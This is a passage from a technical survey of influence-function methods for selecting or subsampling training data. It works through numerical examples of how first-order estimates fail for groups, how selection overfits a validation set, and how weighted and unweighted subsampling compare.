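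The formula leaves out the effect of having less data. Deleting a random half of the training set has an expected covariance of zero, so the predicted increase in test loss is also zero. In Wang and colleagues' own experiments, removing a random 5% of the training data raised the test loss on 9 of 14 data sets.

In a footnote, Wang and colleagues assume that the weight changes are small and that each example affects the loss independently. These assumptions may not hold when many examples are removed at once. The formula also covers only the validation examples, so their lemma shows that the predicted loss on those examples falls, not that the subset model will do better on new data.

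Zero-threshold removal gives the lowest predicted loss of any subset, because it drops every example that raises the predicted loss and keeps every example that lowers it. The formula therefore gives no reason to prefer probabilistic sampling. Wang and colleagues prefer it because, they argue, a hard threshold fits the subset too closely to the validation examples.

### When many examples go at once

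In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested how well summed scores predict the effect of removing a whole group. They fitted regularised logistic regressions to five data sets, including hospital records, emails and images of digits. For each data set they built 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. They chose similar examples for most groups, for instance by clustering, to make the estimates as inaccurate as possible. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was still between 0.89 and 0.99, although the predicted sizes were often far off. When they grouped a data set of sentence pairs by the crowdworker who wrote them, the correlation was between 0.77 and 0.86.

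These results are encouraging for convex models, but they support data selection less than they appear to. Summed scores generally understated the effect of removing a group, except when the removal lowered the loss, which is what a developer wants. In that case the prediction can be too optimistic, as it was for the 9. The wide range of group sizes probably also raised the correlations, since larger groups tend to have larger predicted and actual effects, and choosing between two groups of the same size is harder. Koh and colleagues also constructed artificial data in which the summed scores had the opposite sign to a more accurate estimate, and they could not fully explain why the scores were so much more accurate on real data.

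Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, show that adding up effects can fail in linear regression even if the developer knows the exact effect of removing each single example. One reason is that similar examples hold the fit in place for each other. If c identical examples each have leverage h, removing all of them has

c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

times the effect of removing one. For three copies with a leverage of 0.3, the ratio is 21, not 3. Deleting one copy changes little because the other two still pull the line towards the same place, but deleting all three releases it. *When unlearning is free* (2025) gives the same warning about examples with low influence: duplicates can each look dispensable when the group is not.

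Conversely, removing two examples that each look harmful can have less effect than removing only one of them, because the second example becomes helpful once the model is fitted without the first.

Some of these errors can be corrected. *Rescaled Influence Functions* adjusts each example's estimate for its leverage, which made the predictions for logistic regressions much more accurate in tests that removed 0.1% to 5% of the data. But this method still adds up the individual effects, so it would give a ratio of 3 for the three copies. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* instead adds a term for the curvature of the validation loss. For the 9, this term is ½ × 1.5² = 1.125, which reduces the predicted fall from 2.25 to 1.125, close to the actual fall of 1. On groups of similar examples, the term improved the rank correlation between the predictions and the results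 of retraining for all six pairs of data set and model, by up to 0.67.

### Rescoring in rounds

A developer can also drop a few examples, retrain, and compute new scores before dropping more. In the four-point problem, removing the 9 moves the fitted mean to 1, which is below the validation mean of 1.5. The points 0, 1 and 2 now have scores of +0.5, 0 and −0.5, so the 0, which used to be the most helpful point, is now harmful. Dropping it moves the mean to 1.5, where every score is zero and the process stops. A developer who removed two points using only the original scores would have dropped the 9 and the 2, leaving a mean of 0.5.

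Hu and colleagues studied the most careful version, which removes one example per round and rescores the rest. They prove that when the effects of two examples partly cancel, this method finds the best pair to remove, provided that pair includes the single most influential example. In tests on a linear regression, a logistic regression and a small neural network, it produced a larger average effect than one-pass removal for every number of removed examples they tried. However, their goal was to change the model's output on one test point as much as possible, and they caution against confusing this with data selection.

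Rescoring doesn't solve the problem of duplicates. Each copy looks unimportant while the others remain, so the procedure may start with a different example and never correct the mistake. Rescoring also takes a lot of computation. Removing 5% of 60,000 examples one at a time takes 3,000 refits, and Hu and colleagues trained five networks per round to average out the randomness of training. Removing 300 examples per round would take only ten rounds, but would ignore the interactions within each batch.

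Wang, Huan and Li argue that one round of removal is enough, because a ResNet-20 image network retrained on the reduced data had far fewer examples with positive scores than before. A lower count is a weak reason to stop. The scores always sum to zero at an exact minimum, so a few large positive scores can balance many small negative ones. A low count may also just mean that the network hasn't reached a minimum. Wang, Huan and Li also argue that the removals are independent because they all happen at once, but removing examples together makes their interactions matter.

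*What Is The Performance Ceiling of My Classifier?* (Nahin, Xiao et al., 2025) proposes a different way to tell whether a classifier can still improve, which scores each training example's effect on each class separately. If an example harms every class, dropping it should help them all. If every example helps some classes and harms others, reweighting several examples together may still improve all of them. With two classes, no room for improvement is left when each example's effect on one class is about equal and opposite to its effect on the other. This criterion is also first-order and depends on the validation examples, but it would detect a removal that lowers the average loss while harming a small class.

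For language models, computing the scores takes much of the time. Su, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*, measured how quickly gradient-similarity scores go out of date during fine-tuning. They combined training gradients saved at one checkpoint with fresh validation gradients from 40 steps later. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.95 to 0.99 with the ranking from a full recomputation, but its top 10% missed 10 to 22% of the examples that the full recomputation selected. Recomputing the gradients of only the top 30% recovered the same selection and made this stage about 3.5 times faster. Su and colleagues compared checkpoints from a single training run, and scores may change more when the developer removes data and retrains from scratch.

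### Why the top of the ranking looks alike

Interactions between examples matter more when the subset is small. Near-duplicates have similar gradients and therefore similar scores, so if one ranks near the top, the others usually do too. Once the subset contains one, adding the rest teaches the model little.

A related problem is that averaging the validation gradient favors common skills over rare ones. Suppose 90% of the validation examples need one skill and 10% need another, and that the gradients for the two skills are perpendicular and equally long. The averaged gradient is nine times as large in the first skill's direction as in the second's. Training examples for the first skill therefore get scores nine times as high, and a small subset may contain no examples for the second.

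*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* reports that, for small networks trained on images of digits and clothes, small subsets with the best individual scores came from only a few classes. Networks trained on these subsets did worse than networks trained on random subsets. A greedy version of the paper's method, which picks one example at a time and penalises overlap with those already chosen, covered the classes about as evenly as random selection and gave a lower test loss.

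Su and colleagues found a similar failure in a language model. They mixed 5,000 grade-school maths problems with 5,000 general instructions, and used maths problems as the validation set. The 1,000 top-scoring examples were all maths problems, but a model fine-tuned on them scored 13 points lower on a maths test than one fine-tuned on random examples from the mixture. They attribute this to the narrow range of sources and prompt lengths among the selected examples. When they set quotas for both and took the top-scoring examples within each quota, the model scored 12 points higher than the one fine-tuned on random examples. The developer has to decide which kinds of variety the quotas should cover, although clustering the gradients can replace the source labels.

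Zhao, Kawanishi and colleagues (2026), in *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning*, build the penalty for overlap into the objective. Each step adds the candidate with the highest value of

relevance − 2λ × (total similarity to the examples already chosen),

where relevance is the summed gradient similarity to the validation examples. If the checkpoint weights sum to one, the similarity of two examples runs from 0 for opposite gradients to 2 for gradients in the same direction. Suppose the subset already contains one example, and the next two candidates are a near-duplicate with relevance 9 and similarity 1.9, and an unrelated example with relevance 7 and similarity 1. With λ = 1 the near-duplicate wins by 5.2 to 5, and with λ = 2 the unrelated example wins by 3 to 1.4. The developer therefore has to choose λ as well as the size of the subset. Zhao and colleagues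 designed the method for very small subsets, such as 1,350 examples out of 270,000, where each duplicate takes up a larger share of the space.

### Optimal transport in place of ranking

In *TAROT*, Feng, Nie and colleagues (2024) drop the single ranking and try to match the selected examples to the whole set of target examples, which serves as a validation set. To measure the distance between examples, they compute each example's gradient at several checkpoints, add the gradients up, and compress the result. They then whiten it, which means removing the correlations between its components and giving each component the same variance, so that a few large components can't dominate. Finally, they scale every vector to length one and take the Euclidean distance between them.

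Optimal transport turns these distances into a distance between two data sets. Each set has a total mass of one, spread evenly over its examples. Each move of mass from a selected example to a target example is scored as the mass times the distance between them, and the distance between the sets is the lowest total score for moving all the mass of the selected set onto the target set. Every target example has to receive its share, so selecting ten examples near one target does not reduce the distance that mass must move to reach the others.

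Suppose two targets on a line are at 0 and one is at 10, and the candidates are at 0, 0.1 and 9. Choosing the two candidates with the lowest average distance to the targets selects 0 and 0.1, and their mass must then move an average distance of about 3.32 to match the targets. Selecting 0 and 9 reduces that distance to 1.83, because the mass at 9 is close to the target at 10.

Searching through all possible subsets would take too long, so TAROT uses a shortcut:

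1. Add the nearest candidate to each target example, then the second nearest, and so on.
2. If the developer has fixed the size of the subset, stop when the next round would exceed it. Fill the remaining places with the candidates that the transport calculation rates most useful.
3. If the size is open, split the target set into ten parts. Select candidates using one part, and stop when the transport distance to the other nine parts starts to rise. Repeat this for each part and combine the selections.

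Most of the selection is therefore a nearest-neighbour search, and optimal transport mainly determines the last few examples or when to stop selecting. If it determines when to stop, the developer doesn't have to choose the size of the subset, as all the sampling rules above require.

Feng and colleagues tested TAROT on three kinds of task. One used computer-generated street scenes to help a network label the parts of real street photographs. Using all 24,966 generated images lowered the network's score from 58.98 to 58.21, while TAROT selected about 24% of them and got the highest score of any method. In another task, a network that predicts how vehicles will move did better when trained on a selected subset of about 30% of a large pool of driving data than when trained on the whole pool. LESS and DsDm, which rank examples by their average estimated influence, did well when selecting 5%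 of the data but fell behind with larger subsets.

TAROT's advantage was less consistent on the third task, fine-tuning language models to follow instructions. With 5% of the data, Llama-3.1-8B scored 65.0 on a set of difficult reasoning tasks after training on TAROT's selection and 62.6 after training on LESS's. On a broad test of knowledge, the scores were 66.0 and 65.7. Qwen-2.5-7B scored slightly higher on the knowledge test after training on LESS's selection.

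The street-scene comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because Feng and colleagues repeated TAROT's most useful images more often during training but repeated all of the other methods' images equally often. They didn't do this in the driving task, so that result is stronger evidence for the selection itself. In both tasks, they reported each network's best score on the evaluation data at any point during training, which probably makes all the scores somewhat too high. They also warn that TAROT may overfit when the target set is small or very specific.

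## How selection overfits the validation set

A subset chosen with influence scores can have a low validation loss and still train a worse model than the full data would. Four separate problems can cause this:

- The validation gradient is an average over a limited number of examples, so every score contains sampling noise.
- The developer may remove so many examples that the sum of their scores no longer predicts the effect of retraining.
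- The developer may compare many budgets and sampling rules on the same validation set, and the winner may just be lucky.
- The validation examples may differ systematically from the data the model meets later.

A larger validation set reduces the noise in the scores and makes selecting examples that scored well by chance less likely. It doesn't help if the validation examples come from the wrong source or if too much data is removed. Removing too much isn't strictly overfitting, because it can raise the validation loss along with the test loss. The developer can easily detect it by retraining on the subset and checking whether the validation loss fell by roughly the predicted amount. The other three problems can all leave the validation loss low.

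### How noisy the scores are

Suppose the validation set contains m independent examples, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of their individual gradients at the fitted parameters. Their average, g_val, then has covariance Σ/m. The score of training example i is −g_val · uᵢ, where uᵢ = H⁻¹gᵢ. For a given training set only g_val varies by chance, so

Var(sᵢ) = uᵢᵀ Σ uᵢ / m.

A score's variance falls as 1/m, where m is the number of validation examples, so halving its standard error takes four times as many of them. Doubling the length of a training example's gradient doubles both its score and the score's standard error, so the extreme scores, which selection acts on, tend to be the noisiest. A large score therefore isn't necessarily stronger evidence of harm than a small one.

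To estimate the standard error of a training example's average score, a developer can divide the standard deviation of its scores on the individual validation examples by √m, where m is the number of validation examples. The earlier training example scored +100 on one validation example and −1 on each of 50 others. Its average score is 0.98 with a standard error of 1.98, so the data barely indicate whether the example is harmful.

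The errors in different scores are also correlated, because every score uses the same validation gradient. The covariance between the errors of examples i and j is uᵢᵀΣuⱼ/m. Near-duplicates get nearly the same error, so averaging their scores doesn't cancel the noise as averaging independent measurements would.

The number of validation examples may matter less if they cover the task well. *Optimsyn* (2026) uses influence scores to guide the generation of synthetic medical training data, with validation sets of 100 to 1,273 exam questions. Results with 100 questions chosen to cover a range of skills were nearly as good as with the full set, and better on most benchmarks than with 100 random questions. This is plausible because fixing the mix of skills removes the noise from drawing too many questions of one kind. However, the questions came from the test split of MedQA, which was also one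 of the evaluation benchmarks, so the MedQA score can't be used to detect overfitting to them.

### Selection on error-free data

The effect of the noise is easiest to see when nothing is wrong with the training data. Suppose again that the model is a single number θ with loss ½(θ − z)². The 1,000 training points come from a standard normal distribution and happen to average exactly 0, the true mean, so training on all of them gives the best possible θ. The 100 validation points come from the same distribution and average 0.1, which is too high by one standard error, an ordinary amount.

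The validation gradient at θ = 0 is −0.1, so a training point z has a score of −0.1z, and every point with z < 0 looks harmful. The score's standard error is 0.1|z|, so every score is one standard error from zero.

The table shows the results of several selection rules, assuming the training points follow the normal curve exactly, with no random variation from sampling. Excess loss is the loss minus its lowest possible value, on either the validation set or new data.

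| Rule | Fitted mean | Excess validation loss | True excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0 | 0.0050 | 0 |
| Drop the lowest 5% | 0.109 | 0.00004 | 0.0059 |
| Sigmoid sampling, steepness 1 | 0.08 | 0.0003 | 0.003 |
| Sigmoid sampling, steepness 4 | 0.28 | 0.017 | 0.040 |
| Zero-threshold removal | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

Dropping the lowest 5% almost eliminates the excess validation loss, but only because it moves the fitted mean close to the validation mean, which differs from the true mean by chance. The true excess loss rises from 0 to 0.0059. Zero-threshold removal drops half the data and moves the fitted mean so far past the validation mean that both validation loss and true loss get worse.

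Sigmoid sampling is gentler, but it divides the scores by their range, so their overall size has no effect. If the validation points averaged 0.001 instead of 0.1, the scores would be smaller, but the keep probabilities would be identical and the fit would move just as far. Zero-threshold removal has the same weakness because it uses only the signs of the scores.

### Removing too much

In this example, summing the scores gives a predicted fall of 0.040 in validation loss for zero-threshold removal, although the loss is only 0.005 above its minimum. Both first-order errors described earlier contribute to this overestimate. Based on the scores, the mean should move to 0.40, but it moves to 0.80, far past the value that minimizes the validation loss. Even for the 5% removal, the predicted fall of 0.0103 is about twice the actual fall.

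The validation loss reaches its minimum when the fitted mean is 0.1 and returns to its starting value when the mean is 0.2, after about 10% of the points have been removed. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* includes a curvature term that reduces the predicted benefit when the validation loss curves upward, which explains why this pattern is common. For near-duplicates, the benefit predicted from the summed scores grows in proportion to the group's size, while the curvature term grows roughly with the square of that size.

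The estimate fails sooner when the remaining data constrain the model less. Koh and colleagues analyse what happens when copies of a single training point are removed from a regularised classifier's training set. To a close approximation, the actual change in a prediction lies between the estimated change and 1 + σ/λ times the estimated change, where σ is the largest curvature of the training loss and λ is the strength of the regulariser. A stronger regulariser therefore reduces the possible error.

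The experiments in *Rescaled Influence Functions* gave similar results. For a classifier of film reviews with 512 features, the ordinary influence estimates were accurate when there were many more reviews than features and got worse as the number of reviews fell. For a classifier of dogs and fish with more features than images, the estimates were accurate only under strong regularisation. Where the estimates are less accurate, a developer should expect problems at smaller budgets.

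### When the correction is worth the noise

Selection can help when the training data contain an error to correct. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 training points are at −3 and the other 900 still average 0. The full-data model is now −0.3, with a true excess loss of 0.045. The points at −3 each have a score of 1.08 and fill almost the entire top tenth of the ranking.

Dropping the top 10% brings the fitted mean back to about 0 and almost eliminates the true excess loss. A developer who chose the budget by validation loss would drop about 14%, where the fit matches the validation mean of 0.1. The true excess loss would then be 0.005, still only a ninth of its value before removal. Zero-threshold removal would drop all of the roughly 444 points below −0.3, moving the fit to 0.62 and raising the true excess loss to 0.19. Zero-threshold removal, which overfits clean data, can therefore do harm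 even when a tenth of the data are badly wrong.

These cases follow from a simple rule. Let b be the bias of the training mean (its expected distance from the true mean), let τ be its variance, and let ν be the variance of the validation mean. The expected true excess loss is

½(b² + τ) for the full-data model, and ½ν for a fit that matches the validation mean.

Selecting until the fit matches the validation mean therefore pays when

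b² + τ > ν.

With clean data, the left side is 0.001 and the right side is 0.01, so selection does harm on average. With 100 points at −3, the left side is about 0.091, and selection helps by a wide margin. Selection breaks even with about 32 points at −3. With all 100 bad points, a dozen validation points would be enough for selection to help on average.

Moving only part of the way is usually better. If the fit goes a fraction w of the distance from the training mean to the validation mean, and the two samples are independent, the expected excess loss is

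½[(1 − w)²(b² + τ) + w²ν],

which is lowest at w = (b² + τ)/(b² + τ + ν). For the clean data this is 0.09, which corresponds to dropping about three of the thousand points, and for the contaminated data it is 0.90.

The developer doesn't know b, but the squared gap between the two means has an expected value of b² + τ + ν, so the developer can estimate w as 1 − ν/(observed squared gap). In the clean example, the squared gap is 0.01, the same as ν, so the estimate is zero and the developer should remove nothing. In the contaminated example, the squared gap is 0.16 and the estimate is 0.94.

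The noise increases loss more in larger models. For a correctly specified model with d parameters, fitted by maximum likelihood to m examples, the expected excess loss is about d/(2m). With 100 parameters and 1,000 validation examples, this is 0.05. Selection with a single budget usually adds less loss because it can move the parameters along only one path.

When the training data have no bias and each training point is as noisy as a validation point, the rule requires more validation examples than training examples. *Towards Faithful Data Selection* (Inane, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit for classification, with n training examples, v validation examples, and a selected subset smaller than a third of the training set. For any learning algorithm and any selection method, there is a problem on which the expected error rate is at least a constant times n/(n + v). Another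 learner could reach a near-zero error rate on the same problem with either the full training set or a well-chosen subset.

The construction has about as many rare kinds of input as training examples. Only some of these kinds will appear at test time, and the selector has no way to determine which. An oracle with this information can keep just the examples it needs, but the selector has to preserve information about every kind, which doesn't fit into the subset. The guaranteed error would vanish only if the validation set were far larger than the training set.

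The theorem rules out a universal guarantee, but it gives little indication of how much selection will hurt performance on an ordinary task, because for a subset of 10%, the constant is about 0.00002 and the constructed problem has 2³⁵ (about 34 billion) classes. Inane and colleagues still recommend a different goal, which is to find a subset that produces almost the same model as the full data.

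### Trying many settings on one validation set

Developers usually evaluate more than one subset. Suppose they compare M subset models, and each model's validation loss equals its true loss plus noise with standard deviation s. If the noise has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the lowest validation loss is on average at most s√(2 ln M) below the best true loss. Pintelas and Livieris (2026) derive this bound in *GeNeX* for image networks chosen by validation loss. It equals 2.1s for 10 models, 3.0s for 100 and 3.7s for 1,000. They write that the gap grows at least this fast, but their inequality gives only an upper limit. Subset models that share most of their training examples have similar errors, so the gap is usually smaller.

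This slow growth suggests that trying a few dozen budgets is fairly safe. Setting a separate weight for every training example is much riskier. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization*, compare the two situations. When a developer picks the best of T fixed candidates using m validation examples, the expected gap between the true and validation losses is at most

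(range of the loss) × √(ln T / (2m)).

For a loss between 0 and 1, with 100 candidates and 1,000 validation examples, the bound is 0.048. If the developer instead adjusts the settings by following the gradient of the validation loss for T steps, the bound grows roughly as T^κ/m, where m is the number of validation examples and κ is between 0 and 1. This second bound falls faster than the first as the validation set grows, but it rises much faster with the number of steps than the first does with the number of candidates.

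Using influence scores follows the gradient-following approach, because reweighting the training set by its scores amounts to one gradient step. Repeating the scoring and reweighting in rounds amounts to several gradient steps.

Bao and colleagues took 2,000 images of handwritten digits, mislabelled about half of them, and tuned a weight for each image using 200 validation images. After enough tuning steps, the test loss rose while the validation loss kept falling. A random search over the same weights didn't overfit, but it left the validation loss clearly higher. Penalising large weights or large network parameters reduced the overfitting in most cases. *On Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Optimization Problem* (2022) describes a similar experiment with 2,000 weights and 1,000 validation images. There too, the test loss could rise, and the risk of overfitting grew with the number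 of network training steps between weight updates.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues show that many weak choices can add up. They generated 10,000 attributes unrelated to the labels, for 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones. They kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard error from zero in each. About 500 should pass this filter by chance. A classifier that combined 500 such attributes scored over 63% on the held-out set, although no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% on new data.

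A simple calculation reproduces the result. A correlation that passes the filter by luck averages about 1.5 standard errors, or 0.015. Adding 500 of them gives a signal of 7.6 against noise of 22.4, which corresponds to an accuracy of 63%. Choosing training examples by the sign of their scores overfits in much the same way, since each choice fits a little of the validation set's noise.

Dwork and colleagues also measure reuse by how much information earlier steps revealed. If the results of those steps fit into k bits, the chance that a later conclusion fails to generalise rises by a factor of at most 2ᵏ. Picking one of eight budgets takes three bits, so the factor is at most 8. Specifying an arbitrary 50 examples out of 1,000 takes about 282 bits, which makes the guarantee useless. Scores from a simple model can't produce every subset, so the real risk is between these two cases. For example,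 in the normal-mean problem, the scores can only rank the points from lowest to highest or the reverse.

Their method for safer reuse, Thresholdout, compares a quantity's average on the training set with its average on the held-out set. If the two are close, it reports the training average. Otherwise, it reports the held-out average with added noise. It stops after a fixed number of large disagreements. In the experiment above, it prevented the overfitting.

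Thresholdout could in principle be applied to influence scores. Scores computed against the training loss are all zero at an unregularised minimum, so Thresholdout would report zero unless a score stood out clearly from the noise, but each score that did would use up part of the allowance. A simpler precaution is to keep a separate test set, as in *ZOIF* (2026), a method for selecting language-model training data.

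Evidence from ordinary hyperparameter tuning suggests that repeatedly choosing settings by validation error is usually harmless but occasionally leads to a worse final choice. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed large collections of tuning runs. They define overtuning as the difference between the test error of the final choice and the lowest test error of any setting that had the best validation error at some point during the run. Overtuning differs from the gap between validation and test error, which can be large without affecting which setting is chosen, in which case the developer loses nothing.

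About 60% of the runs had no overtuning. In about 10%, the final choice did worse on the test set than the first setting tried. The rate of overtuning varied widely between collections, from almost none in one to more than half of the runs in two others. These figures exclude the 38.5% of runs in which no leading setting improved the test result by more than 0.001. The clean normal-mean problem would be among them, because keeping everything was the best choice from the start, so the figures may understate how often tuning does harm.

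Schneider and colleagues also describe a study of Kaggle machine-learning competitions by Roelofs and colleagues (2019), which found little overfitting even though competitors heavily reused the public test data. But those competitors adjusted whole models rather than choosing thousands of training examples by their effect on the test data.

### When later data differ from the validation set

None of this theory helps if the validation examples come from the wrong source. In the normal-mean problem, suppose the validation source has a mean that is c away from the true one. Selection then pays when

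b² + τ > c² + ν.

More validation examples reduce ν but leave c² unchanged.

A change in the mix of classes has a similar effect. Pintelas and Livieris assume that examples within each class have the same distribution in both data sets and only the class proportions differ. They show that the losses on the two data sets then differ by at most M times the sum of the absolute differences in class proportions, where M is an upper bound on the average loss in any class.

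For example, suppose a selection lowers the loss on class B by 0.2 and raises it on class A by 0.1. If each class makes up half of the validation set, the validation loss falls by 0.05. If class A makes up 80% of later data, the loss on that data rises by 0.04. Adding more validation data with the same mix would not reveal this problem, because the selection does lower the loss on that mix.

### A bound on worst-case risk

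To support their preference for probabilistic sampling over a hard threshold, Wang and colleagues consider all distributions close to the training distribution. If r is the ratio of an example's new weight to its original weight, they measure the distance to the new distribution by the average of ½(1 − r)² over the training distribution. This is a version of the chi-squared divergence. All distributions within a distance δ form a "ball", and the worst-case risk is the highest average loss that any distribution in the ball produces. For small δ, it equals

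average training loss + √(2δ) × standard deviation of the training losses.

Their theorem concerns how the worst-case risk changes when the scores change. Suppose the weight change that a selection rule applies to an example varies with its score at a rate of at most σ. The theorem then states that the gradient of the worst-case risk with respect to the n scores has a length of at most

σ × √(2δ + 1) / n × √(s₁² + … + sₙ²),

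where each score is a sum over the validation examples. Sigmoid sampling has a finite σ, which the developer can reduce by lowering the steepness. Zero-threshold removal jumps from keeping to dropping at a score of zero, so its σ is infinite and the bound gives no limit.

This bounds how fast the risk changes, not how high it is. A rule that ignores the scores and always keeps the same single example has a σ of zero, so its worst-case risk doesn't depend on the scores, but that risk may be very high. Reversing sigmoid sampling, so that it favours harmful examples, leaves the bound unchanged. An infinite bound isn't evidence of high risk either. In the four-point problem, zero-threshold removal would drop the 9 whether the validation mean was 1.5 or 1.4, so its selection is stable there.

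The ball is also centred on the training distribution, including its errors, and contains only reweightings of the existing training examples. In the four-point problem with δ = 0.02, the worst-case risk of the full-data model is 7.64. Dropping the 9 lowers the validation loss by 1 but raises the worst-case risk to 10.99, so the model scores worse on this measure even if the 9 is an error. The ball also excludes later data that contain a kind of example missing from the training set.

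The proof also has a gap because it assumes that changing one example's score affects only the loss on that example. Reweighting an example changes the parameters and therefore the other losses. The proof then uses the example's influence on the validation loss as an upper bound on its influence on its own loss. In the four-point problem with a single validation example at 1.5, the point at 9 has a score of 9, but extra weight on it changes its own loss at a rate of 36.

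Zero-threshold removal failed on new data in some of the experiments by Wang and colleagues, but the jump at zero is a doubtful explanation. According to their appendix, they ranked the examples by score and kept the best, so a 95% subset excludes the worst-scored 5%. Dropping those examples changes the fitted model much more than dropping 5% scattered through the ranking, which alone could account for the difference.

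### Measuring how far the parameters move

Wang and colleagues don't know the right δ in practice, so they propose a more direct warning sign, the squared distance between the subset model's parameters and the full-data model's. They prove a similar bound on how fast this distance changes with the scores. In their experiments, the hard cut moved the parameters a long way, while sigmoid sampling moved them about as little as random sampling did. Such a small shift limits the possible damage, but it also limits how much the selection can correct.

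The size of the shift doesn't indicate whether it helped. In the clean normal-mean problem, dropping the lowest 5% gives a squared shift of 0.012 and does harm. In the contaminated one, dropping the 100 bad points gives a squared shift of 0.09 and removes nearly all of the error. A developer can interpret the shift better by comparing it with how precisely the validation set locates the best parameters. In the normal-mean problem, the standard error of the validation mean is 0.1, so zero-threshold removal's shift of 0.80 is eight standard errors, while the gap it was supposed to close was only one standard error.

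Another problem with the plain distance in models with many parameters is that it changes when someone rescales a feature. It also gives equal weight to steps in flat and steep directions. Weighting the shift Δ by the Hessian, as ½ΔᵀHΔ, avoids both problems. This quantity approximates the rise in average loss on the full training set, so a developer can measure it by running the subset model on all the original training examples.

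## Removing redundant data to save labels and computation

The methods in this section aim to match the full-data model with fewer labels or less computation. Several of them use the size of an example's effect on the parameters, H⁻¹gᵢ, rather than the influence scores used to drop harmful examples.

### Weighted subsampling

Weighted subsampling keeps example i with probability πᵢ and divides its loss by πᵢ. An example with a one-in-four chance of being kept therefore counts four times when it is kept. On average, the weighted loss of the subset equals the loss of the full training set, whatever the probabilities are, but the probabilities determine how much the fit varies from one draw to the next.

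Ting and Brochu (2018), in *Optimal Subsampling with Influence Functions*, used influence functions to find the best probabilities for large samples and a wide class of models. The best probability is proportional to the size of the example's effect on the parameters. To see why, write aᵢ for that size. The variance that the draw adds to the fitted parameters is proportional to

a₁²(1/π₁ − 1) + … + aₙ²(1/πₙ − 1).

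A small increase in πᵢ lowers this sum at a rate of aᵢ²/πᵢ². If two examples had different rates, moving some probability from the one with the lower rate to the one with the higher rate would lower the sum. The rates are therefore equal at the best allocation, which makes πᵢ proportional to aᵢ, up to a maximum of 1.

In the four-point problem, the points 0, 1, 2 and 9 have effects of size 3, 2, 1 and 6. A developer who wants to keep two points on average should use probabilities of 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 1. The sum above is then 22, compared with 50 if every point has a probability of 1/2. This rule always keeps the 9, which zero-threshold removal drops, because the goal is now to reproduce the full-data mean of 3 and the 9 affects that mean most.

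Small probabilities make the weights unstable. The point at 2 counts as six points when the draw includes it. If a poor estimate of its effect reduced its probability to 0.01, it would occasionally count as 100 points. Its term in the sum would be 99, about twice the total for equal probabilities. Setting a minimum probability limits how large the weights can get.

Raj, Mackey and colleagues (2020) point out in *Model-specific Data Subsampling with Influence Functions* that the formula requires each example's effect at the best parameters, which the developer doesn't know yet. If the developer estimates these effects using a model fitted to a small random sample, a poor fit will produce poor estimates. Even so, Ting and Brochu report that approximate probabilities beat earlier subsampling methods for linear regression.

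### Choosing examples before labelling them

The gradient gᵢ depends on the example's label, so a developer who is trying to save on labelling can't compute it. Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon (2023), in *Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision*, replace the missing labels with predictions from a surrogate, a rough model that only has to predict labels better than chance. The procedure is:

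1. Train the surrogate on a small labelled sample.
2. For each unlabelled example, compute the squared parameter effect that each possible label would give. Average these squares using the surrogate's label probabilities, then take the square root.
3. Draw a subset, with probabilities that rise with the result.
4. Buy labels for the subset only, and train the final model on it.

For logistic regression, the average squared effect is p(1 − p) times a term that depends on the features, where p is the surrogate's probability for one of the two classes. With many features of similar size, the second term varies little between examples, so Kolossov and colleagues sample in proportion to

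(p(1 − p))^α.

Setting α to ½ approximates Ting and Brochu's rule. An example with p = 0.5 is then about five times as likely to enter the subset as one with p = 0.99. A larger α more strongly favours hard examples, which the surrogate is unsure about, while a negative α favours easy ones.

### Why unweighted selection can be more accurate

In step 4, the developer can either divide each example's loss by its selection probability or leave the losses unweighted. Kolossov and colleagues call the unweighted version biased, because the average loss of the subset no longer matches that of the full data. The fitted parameters can still approach the right values as the amount of data grows, if selection uses only the features and the model correctly describes how labels depend on them.

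The unweighted version does better because it can increase the curvature of the loss. With one parameter, the variance of the fit is approximately the total gradient variance of the selected examples divided by the square of their total curvature. Weighting keeps the average curvature of the loss the same whichever examples the rule favours, because it shrinks the contribution of examples that are likely to be selected. Without weights, favouring examples with high curvature makes the loss steeper around its minimum, so the estimate of the parameter is more precise.

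The effect is easy to calculate for a line through the origin, y = θx + noise, where x is uniform between −1 and 1 and the loss is ½(y − θx)². An example's curvature is x², so points near zero contain almost no information about the slope. The best unweighted rule keeps the fraction g of examples with the largest |x|, which are those with |x| of at least 1 − g. These examples contain a share

1 − (1 − g)³

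of the total curvature, and the variance of the slope is inversely proportional to that share. The best weighted rule keeps each example with probability 2g|x|, as long as g is at most ½, and multiplies the full-data variance by 3/(4g). The ratio of the unweighted error to the weighted error is therefore

4g / (3(1 − (1 − g)³)).

The table gives the variance of the slope as a multiple of its value with the full data.

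| Kept fraction g | Random | Best weighted | Best unweighted | Unweighted ÷ weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.0 | 7.5 | 3.7 | 0.49 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.14 | 0.76 |

Half of the labels are enough to get within 14% of the full-data variance. The gap between the weighted and unweighted rules can be much larger when a few examples have far more extreme features than the rest. Kolossov and colleagues give a case in which the weighted error is about 30 times the unweighted error for very small subsets, and prove that this factor has no upper limit.

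All of this assumes that the relationship is a straight line. If y is actually x³, the best line through the origin for the full data has a slope of 0.6, but a line fitted to the outer tenth of the points has a slope of about 0.91, and collecting more data doesn't correct this. Weighted subsampling still converges to 0.6, so a developer who doubts the model has a reason to accept the extra variance that the weights add. Using the labels to select points can cause the same kind of bias even when the model is correct, because it changes which labels appear for a given set of features.

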